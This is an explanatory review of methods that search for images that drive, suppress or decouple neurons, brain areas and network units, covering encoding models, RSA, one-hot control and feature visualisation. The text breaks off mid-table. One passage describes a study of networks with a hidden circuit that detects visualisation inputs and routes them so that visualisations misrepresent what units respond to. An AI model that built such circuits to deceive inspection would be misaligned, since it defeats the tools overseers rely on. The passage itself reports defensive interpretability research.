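# Searching for images on which two network components agree or disagree

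## Components, responses and the search loop

Researchers mostly study neural networks, biological or artificial, one part at a time, by showing the network many images and noting which ones make that part respond. More recently, they have also studied parts in pairs, using a program to search for images that activate both parts, or that activate one and suppress the other. They treat these images as evidence of what the two parts share and what is specific to one. The technique comes from visual neuroscience, where the parts are neurons or brain areas, but researchers can also use it on artificial vision networks.

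The human visual areas V1 and V4 illustrate the problem. V1, the primary visual cortex, is the main cortical target of signals from the eye, and V4 lies three steps further along the visual hierarchy. In *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (2025) computed how strongly each area responds to 73,000 photographs of everyday scenes and found that the two sets of responses were highly correlated. Cluttered plates of food produce strong responses in both areas and empty skies produce weak ones, so the areas would look much the same if compared on a few random photographs. But dense green vegetation drives V1 and suppresses V4, while a plane against a plain sky does the reverse. A search that scores every photograph by the gap between the two responses ranks these exceptions first.

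Gifford and colleagues call their method relational neural control, and they call an image that puts the areas into a chosen state a controlling image. Aligning two areas means finding images that drive both or suppress both. Decoupling them (the paper says "disentangle") means finding images that drive one and suppress the other. Both terms also have a definition for patterns of activity, which is given later.

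### Components and their responses

A component here is any part of a network whose response to an image can be read out. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023) describes a common type of artificial vision network, in which many small units sit in successive layers and each layer applies a set of filters across the image. In such a network, a component can be a single unit, a channel (one filter's output over all positions) or a whole layer. Its response is the number or list of numbers that the program computes, which is the same every time for the same image.

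Responses are harder to measure in brains than in artificial networks. For a single neuron, the response is usually its firing rate over a short window after the image appears. For a brain area in a living person, it usually comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Readings vary between showings of the same image, and they are expensive to collect. The Natural Scenes Dataset, the fMRI collection used in the V1 and V4 comparison, is very large for the field, but each of its eight participants saw at most 10,000 of the 73,000 photographs, up to three times each. Only 1,000 photographs were assigned to all eight.

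### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model predicts a brain response from an image. The ones that Gifford and colleagues built have two stages. First, a convolutional network turns the image into maps of visual features. Then a separate readout for each voxel learns which region of the image matters to that voxel and how much weight to give each feature. Training adjusts both stages to reduce the squared error between predicted and measured responses. The team fitted a separate model for each person and brain area on 9,000 photographs and held back 515 for testing. They could then use the models to compute every participant's response to all 73,000 photographs, including the tens of thousands that the person had never seen. Responses computed this way are called *in silico*, and responses measured in a living brain are called *in vivo*.

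Judging such a model takes some care, because nothing about an image predicts the noise in a scanner reading. Suppose a model accounts for 36% of the variance in a voxel's responses. That could be a poor result or very nearly the best one possible. The noise ceiling, the share of variance that a perfect model would explain, tells the two apart. To estimate it, the team worked with responses rescaled to a total variance of 1, took the average variance across repeats of the same image as noise, and counted the remainder as signal. If *s* is the signal's standard deviation divided by the noise's, and *n* is the number of repeats averaged together, then

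ceiling (%) = 100 × s² / (s² + 1/n)

A voxel with a noise variance of 0.8 has a signal variance of 0.2, which makes *s* equal to 0.5. Its ceiling is 20% for a single reading and about 43% for the average of three. Measured against 43%, the model that explained 36% has captured 84% of what there was to explain. (The analysis kept only voxels with *s* above 0.5.)

On this normalised scale, the models of Gifford and colleagues averaged 78% in V1 and 53% in V4. Their scores dropped to 61% and 39% on 284 artificial images that were quite unlike the photographs used to fit them. Such images are often called off-manifold, where the manifold is the range of natural images that the model learned from. The drop matters because some kinds of search can produce images outside that range.

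### Propose, score, alter, repeat

The search is a loop in which a program proposes some images, a component responds to each, and the program turns each response into a score. The program then keeps or alters the images that scored best and proposes a new batch, repeating until the scores stop rising or time runs out.

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes one chosen component respond as strongly as possible. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) give an example in *XDream*, using the "goldfish" unit of a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program started from what looked like noise and ran for 500 rounds of 20 images, 10,000 in all. The final image produced an activation of 72.42. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs reached 30.67, and the best of more than 1.4 million reached 40.55 (both were pictures of goldfish). The same search cycle can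 be used for two components by changing the score. Adding the two responses favours images that activate both components strongly, while subtracting one from the other favours images that activate one much more than the other.

The simplest source of images is a fixed library. When the target is a single photograph, there is little need for a search loop, since a program can score the whole library once and sort it. Searching for a set of photographs does require a loop, because there are far too many ways to pick 50 out of 73,000 to try them all. A library keeps the search among realistic images, but it also limits the results to what people have photographed.

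A program can instead change pixels directly. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* is the start of the title of a 2026 paper that sets this out for model neurons standing in for voxels. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* states the goal as

x\* = arg max [A(x) + R(x)]

where A(x) is the unit's response to image x, and R(x) is a regulariser, a term that holds the search to a suitable part of the space of images. The search starts from random noise. Without some restriction of this kind it has every possible arrangement of pixels open to it, and hardly any of those look like anything.

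The remaining option is to search with an image generator, a trained network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The search changes these numbers instead of editing pixels directly. DeePSiM, used by both Xiao and Kreiman and Gifford and colleagues, takes 4,096 numbers and tends to produce textured, half-abstract pictures. BigGAN takes 256 and produces photorealistic images of single objects. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran the two side by side on the same sites in macaque visual cortex. In V1, searches with DeePSiM raised the firing rate significantly in all ten sessions, and searches with BigGAN in none. In V4, DeePSiM succeeded in 37 of 38 sessions and BigGAN in 20. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing, the two were almost equal, at 67 and 65 out of 106.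 A failed search may therefore reflect the limits of the generator rather than those of the neuron.

Programs also differ in how they improve an image. A gradient gives, for every pixel or latent number at once, the direction of change that would raise the score and how steeply the score would rise. It is efficient, but computing it requires the component's full wiring and weights, which are available for an artificial network or an encoding model but not for a living neuron. Evolutionary search needs only the scores. It keeps the best latent vectors, recombines them, adds random mutations and tests the offspring. Xiao and Kreiman compared a genetic algorithm of this kind with a method that estimates the gradient from small trial steps. With noise-free responses, the gradient method did better on units in the later layers and worse on units in the earlier ones. When they added random variation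 modelled on the spiking of neurons, it did worse in every layer they tested.

### Three meanings of "closed loop"

Papers in this area often describe their experiments as "closed-loop", and the phrase covers three quite different arrangements.

In the strictest version, live brain responses guide the search directly, without a model of the neuron. Wang and Ponce showed each image to a monkey for 100 milliseconds and used the neuron's firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after onset as the score. They passed the scores to the optimiser, which proposed the latent vectors for the next block. The drawbacks are that every image takes recording time and that noise in the neuron's responses directly affects the scores.

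In other studies, a model guides the search and brain responses are measured again only at the end. In the "inception loops" of *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), the experimenters recorded the activity of thousands of mouse neurons during 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict it, used that network to synthesise new images, and recorded the same neurons' responses to them. Gifford and colleagues also finished with a scanner test, in six people whose data had not been used to build the models. They call this "closing the empirical cycle", which here means checking a completed search with one round of measurement.

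The whole cycle can also run inside a model. Xiao and Kreiman used network units in place of neurons to test the search method under controlled conditions. Running the search in a model is enough when the artificial network is itself the object of study, but when the model stands in for a brain, the result is a prediction about that brain. Xiao and Kreiman note that a model fitted to a neuron allows unlimited queries and efficient optimisation, while searching directly on the neuron avoids the risk that the model extrapolates badly.

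### Averages and patterns

A brain area or a network layer gives many numbers per image, and there are two common ways to handle them. The univariate response is their average, and the multivariate response is the whole pattern across voxels or units. Two areas can match on one of these responses and differ on the other. In an invented example, three areas, A, B and C, have three voxels each and respond to four images as follows.

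| Image | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Kite | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Hedge | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Lawn | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |

The univariate response is 2 in every cell, so averages alone don't distinguish the three areas, or the images within any area. The patterns do differ, but comparing them directly requires knowing which voxel of A corresponds to which voxel of B, and real areas don't even have the same number of voxels. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 paper, explains how to avoid matching voxels by comparing images with each other within each area and then comparing the resulting tables.

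Such a table is a representational similarity matrix (RSM). Each entry is the correlation between an area's patterns for two images. In area A, the patterns for the plane and the kite deviate from their means by (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0), which gives a correlation of 0.5. Four images make six pairs:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane and kite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plane and hedge | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
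| Plane and lawn | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kite and hedge | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kite and lawn | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Hedge and lawn | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then correlates one column with another. The score measures whether two areas group and separate the images in the same way. A and B score 1 although no image evokes the same pattern in both, while A and C score about 0.04 even though the plane and the kite evoke exactly the same patterns in both.

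For multivariate responses, aligning two areas means finding a set of images with a high RSA score, and decoupling them means finding a set with a score near zero. A strongly negative score would not count as decoupling, because the two areas' similarities would still be related. Gifford and colleagues used sets of 50 images, which give 1,225 pairs.

In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) measure dissimilarity, typically as 1 minus the correlation, and recommend comparing tables of dissimilarities by rank order, because a model's distances may not be linearly related to those measured with a scanner. Gifford and colleagues used the ordinary Pearson correlation instead.

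### Probes

An older and more common way to find out what a component carries is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a chosen property from the component's activity, such as whether the image contains an animal. The researcher labels a collection of images, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, a simple readout can recover the property from the activity. Neuroscientists call the same procedure decoding, and Nili and colleagues describe its linear version as a way to learn what information is "present for linear readout" in each region.

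In *Catalyzing in silico neuroscience with a toolkit of accurate encoding models*, Gifford, Bersch and colleagues (2025) simulated recordings of electrical activity at the scalp in response to 100 animate and 100 inanimate objects. They then trained decoders on the simulated responses at successive moments after the image appeared. The decoders were best at identifying the object at 105 milliseconds and best at telling whether it was animate at 200 milliseconds, in line with earlier findings from human brains. The researchers chose both properties before the analysis began, whereas a search over images can start without naming any property.

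## Images made for one unit at a time, from 2009

The simplest way to search without first naming a property is to start from the response of one unit. Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation for artificial networks in 2009, according to Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Researchers could already collect the photographs that activated a unit most, but a photograph mixes many features. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. The grass may contribute to the response, or it may just happen to be there. If an image built from scratch to activate the unit also contains grass, the grass is more likely to contribute.

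### From pixels to generators

Without its regulariser, the formula given earlier for activation maximisation becomes

x\* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and "arg max" means the image at which that activation is highest. Starting from a random image, a program repeats the step

x ← x + η∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) is the gradient and η is a small step size.

The result usually looks like noise. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, and the program can change each one separately. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 scattered at random. If the program moves every number by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, yet the change looks like faint static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, so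 the positive and negative weights mostly cancel out. Many tiny changes can add up in a similar way in real units, although these are not simple sums. Nguyen and colleagues call images "fooling" if they excite a unit without resembling the natural images it learned to detect.

Early remedies were handwritten rules. Some researchers blurred the image between steps, some penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, and some shifted the image slightly at each step so that only robust patterns survived. These rules made the results easier to recognise, but they also built in the researcher's assumptions about what an image should look like. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that they may bias the outcome.

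Nguyen and colleagues let a trained generator supply the assumptions instead. They searched for a latent vector y:

ŷ = arg max [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

Here G(y) is the image the generator produces from y, and the second term is a small penalty on large latent values, with λ set to 0.005. The gradient runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the latent vector y. The weights of both networks stay fixed while y changes.

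The generator, from the DeePSiM family, had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activity in a late layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. A second network learned to tell the reconstructions from real photographs, while the generator learned to make them harder to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues searched through this generator and obtained recognisable pictures for output units such as "candle". They argued that the overall structure of these pictures came from the classifier and not from the generator.

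The images were best when the target network was CaffeNet itself, and they got worse as the target's architecture became less like CaffeNet's. The team chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. A recognisable image is therefore not evidence that the search has found what activates the unit most.

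### Searches on living brains

None of this works directly on a living neuron, which provides no gradient. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, kept the generator and replaced the gradient with the genetic algorithm described above. The generator makes the images more natural and the search practical. When the algorithm altered raw pixels instead, it did poorly on most of the layers tested, though it did about as well as the generators on an early one. With the generator, they tried 100 units in each of four layers in several networks. For the vast majority, the search found an image that activated the unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did.

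Ponce and colleagues applied the method to macaque monkeys in the same year. Xiao and Kreiman report that the resulting images activated neurons along the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas involved in recognising objects, more strongly than a large set of natural images did. From 2019, other groups used fitted models to control several neurons at once.

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with the same generator, gives a fuller record of how often such searches succeed. It reports 252 experiments in two monkeys. Each experiment began with 30 random latent vectors. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the spread of its next guesses to the directions that have worked so far, then used the neurons' firing rates to propose new vectors. The team compared the final images with the first generation and with reference images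 chosen in advance because the recording site responded strongly to them. For each comparison, the table gives the share of experiments in which the final images drew the stronger response, first for monkey A and then for monkey B.

| Recording site | Better than first generation | Better than reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Border of V1 and V2 | 96.6%, 91.4% | 96.6%, 88.6% |
| V4 | 85.7%, 93.3% | 78.6%, 66.7% |
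| Inferotemporal cortex | 71.4%, 83.3% | 61.4%, 55.0% |

Searches in inferotemporal cortex also took longer, needing about 17 generations to reach half of their final response, compared with 11 or 12 at the V1/V2 border. Sites at the V1/V2 border often produced colourless contours, while sites in inferotemporal cortex produced features such as rounded pink shapes around dark, eye-like spots. Rose and colleagues interpreted the slower searches as a sign that neurons in later areas respond to more specific features. But they used only one generator, so it is hard to rule out that the searches were slower because the generator was worse at making what those neurons respond to.

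Researchers have also tried a live loop in people, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. An EEG signal combines the activity of very many neurons, so the target is a pattern across electrodes rather than a single unit. In *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten participants memorised a target image and then looked at a series of other images. A program compared features of each EEG response with those of a target response, and used the similarity to choose and generate the next images. Over ten rounds, participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the one they had memorised.

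The evidence is still thin. The analysis relating EEG scores to ratings included only six people. The team had excluded four others for poor recordings, without documenting a numerical threshold for exclusion. In a separate experiment on emotion, the program used the participants' own ratings, not EEG.

### Two generators on the same neuron

Wang and Ponce compared DeePSiM and BigGAN (success rates by area appear above) to separate the neuron's contribution from the generator's. In each session they picked one recording site in a macaque's V1, V4 or posterior inferotemporal cortex and ran two searches on it at once, one per generator, each with its own optimiser. They randomly interleaved the images from both searches so that a drifting electrode or a tired animal would affect both alike. They ran 170 paired searches in two monkeys and kept 154, dropping sessions that were unstable or too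 short.

At one posterior inferotemporal site, the DeePSiM search produced a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search produced a bird-like creature on grass. The two sets of final images drove the site about equally. The bird's neck has a curved edge much like the one in the DeePSiM image, which suggests that the site may respond to that edge. A researcher with only the BigGAN result might have concluded that the site responded to birds.

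To see whether such overlaps were common, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's responses, then correlated the maps from the two searches. The median correlation was 0.13 for searches on the same site and 0.004 for searches on different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation. Whole images were also barely more alike for the same site than for different sites, scoring 0.414 against 0.397 on a similarity measure taken from an artificial network. Some content therefore recurs across generators, but much of any one image could come from the generator used.

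Two images can also get the same score from responses that differ in timing. Among the paired searches in which both generators succeeded, the final responses in V4 averaged 90% of the session's highest level with DeePSiM and 78% with BigGAN. In posterior inferotemporal cortex, both averaged 82%. That score is an average over the window from 50 to 200 milliseconds. At the inferotemporal sites, DeePSiM images evoked stronger responses up to about 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN images did from 110 milliseconds on.

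In artificial networks, unlike in cortex, searches with DeePSiM reached higher activations than searches with the other generator in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the final classification layer. A generator that works well for an artificial network may therefore work less well for a brain area. The study can't show which property of the generators matters, because they differ in architecture, training and the features they use.

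### Many images for one neuron

A search returns the best image it found, but others may be nearly as good. When Xiao and Kreiman started their search from ten different sets of random vectors, the final activation barely changed. The resulting images had similar colours and shapes but differed pixel by pixel.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* studies this variation. Using their fitted model of mouse V1, the researchers made the most exciting image for each neuron. They then made 20 more that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each kept at least 85% of the best image's predicted response. They call these 20 images varied exciting inputs.

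They first tried the method on simulated neurons with known behaviour. For a simulated simple cell, which responds to stripes of one orientation in one exact position, the method produced near-identical images. For a simulated complex cell, which tolerates shifts in the stripes' position, it produced images with the stripes shifted. Real mouse neurons ranged between these extremes, and many showed a form of tolerance that the team had not seen before. These neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field, the region of the view to which a neuron responds, but almost any crop from a particular texture worked in the other part. A single best image would show the pattern next to the texture but would not show that only the texture could be shifted.

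The team then showed the images to the mice. In 500 neurons from eight animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the 85% required in the model. The team had chosen neurons with high predicted variety for this test, so the figure does not describe V1 as a whole. To check that the animals' visual systems could tell the images apart, they used a classifier to identify which of two varied images a mouse was seeing from the activity of the surrounding V1 population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

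A search through photographs would have missed much of this variety. The researchers ran more than 41 million natural image patches through the model, and only 0.006% reached the 85% level. Only 37% of neurons had more than 20 such patches, and those patches varied less than the synthetic images did.

Comparing two neurons by looking at their best images side by side can be misleading. The two images may look quite different even if each neuron responds strongly to both. They may also look alike even though the neurons tolerate different changes to the image. A reliable comparison requires measuring both neurons' responses to the same images.

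### Low responses and suppressing features

Activation maximisation finds only images that produce a high response in a unit, but decoupling two components also requires images that produce a low response in one of them. A response can be low because the feature that excites the unit is absent or because another feature suppresses it. For example, a neuron might fire 20 times a second when the animal looks at a plain grey screen, 60 times for a curved edge and 5 times for a fine grid. A picture with neither curve nor grid might leave it at 20. The grid pushes it below that baseline, so the neuron's firing also carries information about the grid.

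Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found that many neurons in macaque V1 and V4 behave like this one. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, fitted models to them, and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose models predicted responses to new images well enough. They then used gradient ascent to find each neuron's most exciting input and gradient descent to find its least exciting input. They also ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response and looked at both ends of the list.

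The team concentrated on neurons with a graded range of responses, since a neuron that is almost silent at baseline has little room to go lower. Among these, V1 neurons often fired less in response to a particular combination of orientation, stripe width and texture, and V4 neurons fired less in response to particular contours, colours or textures. Using a measure of similarity tuned to human judgements, the team found that a neuron's most suppressing photographs resembled one another more than random photographs did for all 168 of the graded V4 neurons and 281 of the 315 in V1.

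Several checks make it less likely that the structure came from the models alone. The researchers matched the images for overall contrast, and newly trained models, including one with a different architecture for V4, also ranked the suppressing images near the bottom. More directly, brain recordings showed that among the test photographs the monkeys had seen, the one with the lowest predicted response tended to produce firing below baseline.

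That check covered only 75 test images in V1 and 150 in V4, and most of the other evidence comes from models. Karantzas and colleagues also caution that matching overall contrast doesn't fully equalise the effective contrast for a nonlinear neuron. The two features also leave much unexplained. In the graded V4 neurons, an image's similarity to the most exciting and most suppressing photographs accounted for 23% of the variation in predicted responses, compared with 4% for random photographs.

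In the same study, features that excited one neuron often suppressed another in the same area. The pattern held when the team tested images from one monkey on models of the other monkey's neurons. An image that excites neuron A and suppresses neuron B may therefore contain a single feature that affects both in opposite directions, in which case the feature is not unique to A. A baseline measurement helps distinguish this case from one in which nothing in the image affects B.

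### What people learn from the images

When researchers use activation maximisation on artificial networks, they usually call it feature visualisation. They want a person to be able to understand the unit by looking at the image. Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing participants some images that strongly activated a unit (one channel of the Inception V1 network) and some that weakly activated it, then asking which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when the example images were synthetic and 92% of the time when they were photographs, which served as a simple baseline. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people.

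Predicting which whole photograph activates a unit might favour photographs as examples. The usual argument for synthetic images is that they isolate the cause of a response, so Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task to test causal understanding in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered by a square in that patch's average colour, and asked which version would activate the unit more. Online participants got 67% right with synthetic examples, 66% or 67% with the alternatives, including ordinary photographs, and 60% with no examples. The synthetic images helped somewhat, but not measurably more than the alternatives, even though this task should have suited them best.

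Both experiments used a single network from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the comparison to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every network. One network had been trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, which should reduce the problem of noise-like solutions. Its synthetic images were more helpful than those of the ordinary version.

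These studies measure what people can do with the images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether the images reflect how a network handles photographs. They first built networks designed to produce misleading visualisations. One had a small added circuit that detected whether the input was a photograph or an image from a visualisation search, and routed the two differently. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. Applying the circuit to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

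Few networks are built to deceive, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one, Inception V1. If a visualisation of a class shows what the network uses to recognise that class, it should produce activity similar to that of real photographs of the class in each layer. But in the first two thirds of the network, the activity for a visualisation and for photographs of its class was about as dissimilar as the activity for photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. They tested one visualisation method on one network. They proposed the check as a routine test for new methods.

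Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit on predicting a unit's activation from the images that activate it most and least. Suppose the highest activation is 1 and the lowest is 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image can never be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no way of using those two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error, because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points and differ everywhere else. A visualisation can still be informative in a particular case, but the theorem gives a reason to use other images to test what it seems to show. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

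Researchers have since tried to make the images better reflect how networks process photographs. One approach, accentuation, starts from a real photograph and strengthens whatever in it drives the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a new way to constrain the images using image-generating models, on the grounds that earlier methods, which searched for a text-like prompt, lose information when converting an image to a prompt. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends visualisation to features inside image generators.

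*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) departs furthest from the original formula because it doesn't maximise the activation. Its program collects photographs that activate the unit, records how strongly channels in several layers respond to them, and adjusts a new image until its own activations have a similar distribution. This discourages the repeated patterns that maximisation tends to produce, such as many copies of the same eye, because real photographs rarely contain them. The program can also weight each channel by its estimated contribution to the target unit, so that grass behind a bird has little influence on the image for a beak detector.

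Görgün and colleagues report that their images are clearer than those from earlier methods, both on numerical measures and in a study with human participants. They avoid generators because it is unclear which parts of a generated image come from the network under study. Their images depend on the photographs chosen as references, so a feature missing from those photographs is unlikely to appear.

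## Driving one population while holding others down, from 2019

An image that strongly excites one neuron may also excite its neighbours, and a search that scores only one response doesn't prevent this. To separate neighbouring neurons, the score has to include all of their responses. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, designed such a score and tested the resulting images on monkeys. For "stretch" control, an image had to drive one recording site as hard as possible, whatever the other sites did. For "one-hot" control, it had to drive one site while holding all the others down.

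### Pushing single sites past their natural maximum

The team recorded from 107 sites in V4 of three macaques. A site is the position of one electrode, which can pick up spikes from several nearby neurons. The animals first looked at 640 grey-scale pictures, each showing a computer-rendered object, such as a car, a face or a table, over an unrelated photograph. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, a later analysis of the same recordings, reports that each picture was shown 31 to 51 times, enough to average out much of the noise.

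The team then fitted an encoding model to predict the firing rate at each site. The model learned how to weight the image features computed by AlexNet, a network trained to classify photographs. It explained 89% of the variance relative to the noise ceiling.

A program made each image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels directly over 700 gradient steps, according to Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), a short conference version of the study. It used no image generator that could influence the results, but the images looked like no natural object. The model was also less accurate on these synthetic images, at about 54% compared with nearly 90% on natural ones, according to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. The team therefore needed to measure the images' effects in the animals.

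They tested stretch control on 59 sites. The synthetic images drove 68% of the sites harder than any natural image had, with a median gain of 39%. The natural images numbered only 640, none chosen to suit the site, so a larger library might have closed some of the gap. The result still shows that a model fitted to ordinary pictures can be used to find very different images that drive real neurons.

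### The one-hot score

In computing, a "one-hot" list has one entry switched on and all the others switched off. Bashivan and colleagues wanted to put a recorded population into a state like that. They scored each image with the softmax function, which turns a list of responses into shares that add up to 1:

S = exp(yₜ) / [exp(y₁) + exp(y₂) + … + exp(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the responses of the n sites, yₜ is the response of the target site, and exp is the exponential function. The score S is the target's share, which is 1/n when all sites respond equally and approaches 1 as the target's response rises further above the others.

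Suppose there are three sites, with responses measured in standard deviations from each site's average. A photograph produces a response of 2 at the target site and 1 at each of the others. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72), or 0.58. The table compares this photograph with two synthetic images, using invented numbers for all three.

| Image | Target | Site 2 | Site 3 | Score |
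|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stretch image | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.51 |
| One-hot image | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |

The stretch image excites the target most, but it scores lower than the photograph because it excites the other two sites almost as much. The one-hot image excites the target less but scores far higher.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(yₜ) shows that the score depends only on the differences between the target's response and those of the other sites. Responses of 5, 2 and 2 would also score 0.91. A high score therefore means that the other sites are much less active than the target, but they may not be quiet.

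The score also determines which non-target sites the search suppresses most. For each unit of increase at one of these sites, the logarithm of the score falls by that site's share of the total. For the stretch image, the shares of sites 2 and 3 are 0.31 and 0.19, so reducing activity at site 2 raises the score more than an equal reduction at site 3. As the image improves, another site may become the most active non-target site, and the search then suppresses that one most.

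With only two sites, the score depends only on y₁ − y₂ and increases with it, so maximising the score maximises the difference between the two responses. Gifford and colleagues later scored images by this difference in relational neural control, using the average responses of V1 and V4. One-hot control is therefore the first decoupling objective in this line of work. Earlier searches on neurons rewarded only a high response, while one-hot control also penalised any image that excited the wrong neurons.

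### How well one-hot control worked

In 33 one-hot tests by Bashivan and colleagues, the synthetic images raised the score by a median of 57% compared with natural images, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 of the tests. Going from the photograph to the one-hot image in the three-site example raises the score by a similar amount, 58%, but that example has only three sites, and a percentage gain in this score is hard to translate into spikes. An image that scores 0.58 can improve by at most 74%, while one that scores 0.1 could improve tenfold.

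Sites with receptive fields in different parts of the image are easy to separate, because a program can put a strong pattern in the target site's receptive field and leave the rest of the image plain. The result shows where each site's receptive field is, but little about which features the site responds to. Sites with overlapping receptive fields are a harder test, because the program has to find a feature that excites one site and not the other in much the same place. The median gain for these sites was 40%, which is the more relevant figure for learning what a site responds to that its neighbours do not.

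The conference version shows more clearly where the method struggled. In 2018 the team set a stricter goal of keeping every other site at its baseline, meaning its response to the random noise that the search started from. They tried both kinds of control on 62 reliable sites in two monkeys.

| Outcome, out of 62 sites | Stretch | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Search found no image predicted to beat the noise image | 3 | 21 |
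| Target driven above 95% of its natural maximum | 54 | 33 |
| Target driven above its natural maximum | 41 | 19 |

Even in the model, then, the search failed for about a third of the sites when it had to keep the others at baseline. The counts fit either of two explanations. Those sites may respond to much the same things as their neighbours, so that no image excites them alone, or the search may have stopped too early. The program ran only once for each one-hot target but five times, from different noise images, for each stretch target, so stretch control also had more chances to succeed.

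When the search did find an image, the other sites were less active than with stretch images, though often not at baseline. The team described the control as "not yet perfect" in the 2019 paper.

### Small changes to photographs

In later work from DiCarlo's group, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) moved from V4 to inferotemporal cortex. A program made small changes to an existing photograph instead of building an image from noise. The changes had to raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving every other site responding as it had to the original. Both rises and drops at non-target sites therefore counted as side effects, whereas in one-hot control a drop would have improved the score.

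Each experiment took two days. On the first day the team recorded a monkey's responses to more than 10,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight they fitted a model to the responses at around ten reliable sites. The model used features from a version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that had been trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. The program then changed each new photograph over 5,000 gradient steps. On the second day the team showed the monkey the original and changed versions about 40 times each, in random order.

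The team measured the effect by treating the responses of all n sites as a point in a space with one axis per site. Changing the photograph moves the point. The direction modulation, or DM, is the part of the movement along the intended direction. The direction orthogonal modulation, or DOM, is the length of the remaining, unwanted part divided by √(n − 1). For example, suppose the aim is to raise the first of three sites and the responses change by 3, 0.6 and −0.8. The DM is 3. The unwanted part has a length of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the DOM is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

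The program minimised

L = (1 − DM/1000)² + 10⁶ × max(0, DOM − b)

where b is a budget for side effects. No real image could produce a DM of 1,000, so the first part simply pushes the DM as high as it will go. The second part is zero while the side effects stay within the budget and enormous once they exceed it. The team set b between 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations. They had first rescaled the responses so that every site varied equally across natural images and no two were correlated. On that scale, about four standard deviations cover the normal range of a site's responses.

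In one experiment they recorded seven sites and tried to raise three of them, one at a time, on 50 photographs.

| Target site | Normal range, spikes per second | Average with changed photographs | Average shift, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 | 5.4 |
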